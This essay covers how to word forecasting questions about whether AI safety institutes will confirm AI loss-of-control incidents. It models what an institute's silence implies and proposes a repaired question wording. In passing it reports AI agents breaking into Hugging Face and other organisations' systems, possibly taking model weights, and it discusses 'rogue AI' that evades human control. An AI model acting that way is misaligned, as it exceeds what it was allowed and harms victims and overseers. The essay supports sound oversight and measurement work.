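Questions about whether an event will be confirmed are easy to misread as questions about whether it happened. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had taken any OpenAI model weights. If they thought a theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed by the deadline, their forecast implied a 14% chance that the theft had happened.

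### What an institute's silence is worth

The gap between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it is confirmed is much larger when only an institute can confirm it. Let *p* be the chance that an event happens in a given year without the developer disclosing it, and *c* the chance that an institute publicly confirms such an event. Assume the institute never confirms an event that didn't happen. A question that counts only confirmations of these undisclosed events resolves Yes with probability *pc*. If the institute has said nothing by the end of the year, the chance that an event happened is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

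Suppose *p* is 10%, and the institute has a 30% chance of learning of an event, a 50% chance of then being able to check it, a 40% chance of having permission to speak and a 50% chance of choosing to. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps, so *c* is their product, 3%.

Over 1,000 such years, 100 would contain an event and the institute would confirm three of them, so the question would resolve Yes in 0.3% of years. The institute would be silent in the other 997 years, 97 of which would contain an event. Silence therefore lowers the chance of an event from 10% to only 9.7%.

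If 100 out of 1,000 years contained an event, a body that published after 72% of events would confirm 72 of them. It would be silent in the other 928 years, 28 of which would contain an event, so its silence would lower the chance that a given year contained an event from 10% to about 3%.

| Illustrative case | Learns | Can check | May speak | Chooses to speak | Confirms an event | Question resolves Yes | Chance of an event after silence |
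|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| Always learns of events | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Always has permission | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5% | 0.75% | 9.3% |
| Strong reporting and inspection powers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 16% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Reporting, inspection and a duty to publish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 72% | 7.2% | 3% |
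| Complete ban on publication | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Any | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Improving a single condition does little to make confirmation more likely. Even an institute that heard about every event would confirm only one in ten, because it would still often lack records, permission or willingness to speak. If its government forbids it to publish anything, its silence has no value as evidence. CAISI's silence since June 2026 is probably close to that case.

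These figures also depend on the starting estimate. After the incidents of 2026, many forecasters would put the chance of another undisclosed event well above 10%. If the starting estimate were 50%, the first question in the table would resolve Yes 1.5% of the time, and silence would lower the chance of an event only to 49%. Silence from the body that publishes after 72% of events would lower it to 22%.

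Neither institute was the first to confirm an incident in any of the eight company cases of 2026. These cases are not a fair sample, since they include only incidents that somebody disclosed. If they were, a *c* of up to about 31% would be compatible with that record at 95% confidence. With *c* at 31%, silence would lower a 10% estimate to about 7%, so it would be weak evidence even on this fairly generous view of the institutes.

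The chance of confirmation also depends on how serious and public the event is. If an agent shut down a hospital, victims, police and journalists would ask questions, and an institute would find it hard to say nothing. An institute's silence is therefore much better evidence that no such disaster happened than that no agent spent ten minutes on the wrong server.

The assumption that the institute never makes a false confirmation matters because true ones are so rare. If the institute wrongly confirmed an event in one of every 1,000 years in which no event occurred, only about 77% of its confirmations would be correct under the starting figures. An institute would probably be more reliable than that if it had read the logs, but might not be if it had relied on a phone call.

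### The case for strict criteria

People who write forecasting questions have good reasons to insist on an official source. Anyone can check whether a government has published a document, but people can disagree about which reports are "credible." A trader on Manifold complained that a market on the first real AI safety incident depended on the author's own assessment, and said they would gladly bet the probability down to 20% if the criteria were stricter.

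Strict criteria can also settle awkward cases quickly, though some forecasters may find the results pedantic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

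A precisely worded forecasting question can still produce strange results. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. The market would also count him as out if something prevented him "from fulfilling his duties", and *Mantic Monday* raises the question of whether missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift would qualify.

An official source would not settle every dispute about loss of control either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves, as in that attack, from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. People can agree on every fact of the attack and still disagree about whether it counts as loss of control. To avoid that problem, a question needs to define the event strictly, which it can do without limiting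 who may report it.

A question that also accepts disclosures by developers and victims and well-sourced press reports should be more accurate than one that relies on an institute alone. The better argument for relying on an institute is that the broader question could produce more false positives. Suppose the broader question catches 60% of events. With the same 10% chance of an event, it would miss one in 4% of years, compared with 9.7% for the institute-only question. It would be less accurate overall only if it wrongly resolved Yes in more than about one of every 16 event-free years, and a careful resolver should be able to do better than that. The 60% is a guess, but the result does not depend on it much, because the institute-only question misses nearly every event.

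A forecasting question that resolves only on what institutes say makes sense if the asker wants to know what the institutes will do, but it is a poor way to find out whether companies are losing control of their models.

### Drafting a question that relies on an institute

The first thing to settle is which body counts as the institute. When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, two Manifold markets treated the change in opposite ways. *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* resolved Yes, although its creator later wondered whether to reverse the decision. One trader compared the renaming to building a boat from the parts of a car. *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* resolved No, on the grounds that the same organisation had been restructured. A trader had asked how that market would treat a renaming.

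CAISI has since changed its name again and may be absorbed into something larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, for example, proposes an expanded "CAISI+". A question should therefore define a successor by its work rather than its name.

The question should also distinguish a first confirmation from corroboration, based on whether the institute speaks before or after the developer's disclosure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible five days later. If UK AISI had checked the records and named OpenAI on 18 July, its statement would have been a first confirmation that OpenAI had lost control, even though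 the break-in was already public.

Forecasting questions need an explicit rule on whether events in an institute's own tests count. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists UK AISI among the deployers in its July incident, and the $100 million market accepts that database as a source. A resolver could easily count an event from the database that the asker thought of as a government accident.

A question that excluded all tests would be too narrow. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A question that copied this clause would probably exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. A better question would exclude tests run by an institute and include those run by or for a developer.

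A correct forecast can lose if the incident is disclosed too late. The $100 million market covers any incident in 2026, but somebody must have documented it publicly by 31 December. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, and Anthropic disclosed this about eight months later. If every disclosure took that long, a question about 2027 that closed at the end of that year would miss every incident after April. Keeping the question open for another year would include them all.

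Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* handles this better because it counts earlier thefts if an authoritative source attributes them before 2030.

An extra year would also help with other official sources, such as California's yearly incident summaries, which begin in 2027. According to CalMatters (2025), state legislators and the governor will see the individual filings, sometimes redacted. The public summaries will be anonymised, so a question that accepts them should specify whether the source must name the company.

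Denials need more care. In the market on stolen weights, an explicit denial by the victim "weighs heavily against Yes resolution". This is reasonable for a theft, although an embarrassed victim may deny one. In a loss-of-control question, the same clause would give the developer too much influence over how the question resolves. A denial should carry weight only if the body making it names the records it examined, and a refusal to comment should never count as a denial.

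Some questions may still have no clear answer. Barnett's (2023) Metaculus question, *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI*, asked for the government's estimate before 2025 and resolved as Ambiguous, presumably because officials gave no usable figure. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to judge questions that lack a source to resolve them. Such a council could decide whether an action was consequential, but it couldn't obtain evidence that a company had kept private.

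### A weak wording and a repaired one

A weak version of the question might be:

> Will the US or UK AI safety institute confirm an AI loss-of-control incident in 2027?

Neither institute still has that name. A minister's summary of a company blog post might count as confirmation, and so might an accident in UK AISI's own test. It is also unclear whether the incident or the statement has to happen in 2027. If the question resolves No, readers may conclude that no incident happened.

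A repaired version would be:

> Will the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI) publish, by 31 December 2028, a confirmation that an AI developer lost control of a model during 2027? A government body that has taken over most of an institute's frontier model testing counts as its successor. A developer loses control if its AI system takes consequential actions that its operators did not authorise and did not prevent or stop within an hour. The event must arise in the developer's own training, testing or internal use, including tests a contractor runs for it but not tests an institute runs. The institute must name the developer and state that it checked logs, transcripts or other records of the event. Repeating another party's account does not count. The question resolves as "first confirmation" if the institute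 publishes before the developer discloses the event, and as "corroboration" if it publishes afterwards. If both happen, "first confirmation" takes priority. Otherwise the question resolves as "no qualifying statement". Silence, a refusal to comment or a statement that the institute is "not aware" of an event does not count as a denial.

The one-hour limit is arbitrary, but a resolver can apply it more easily than "promptly". The last outcome replaces a plain "No", which readers could more easily mistake for a finding that nothing happened.

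Someone who mainly wants to know whether developers are losing control should ask a second question with the same definition of an event and dates. It should also accept disclosures by developers, findings by outside investigators such as METR, and accounts from victims who can show that a developer's agent was responsible.
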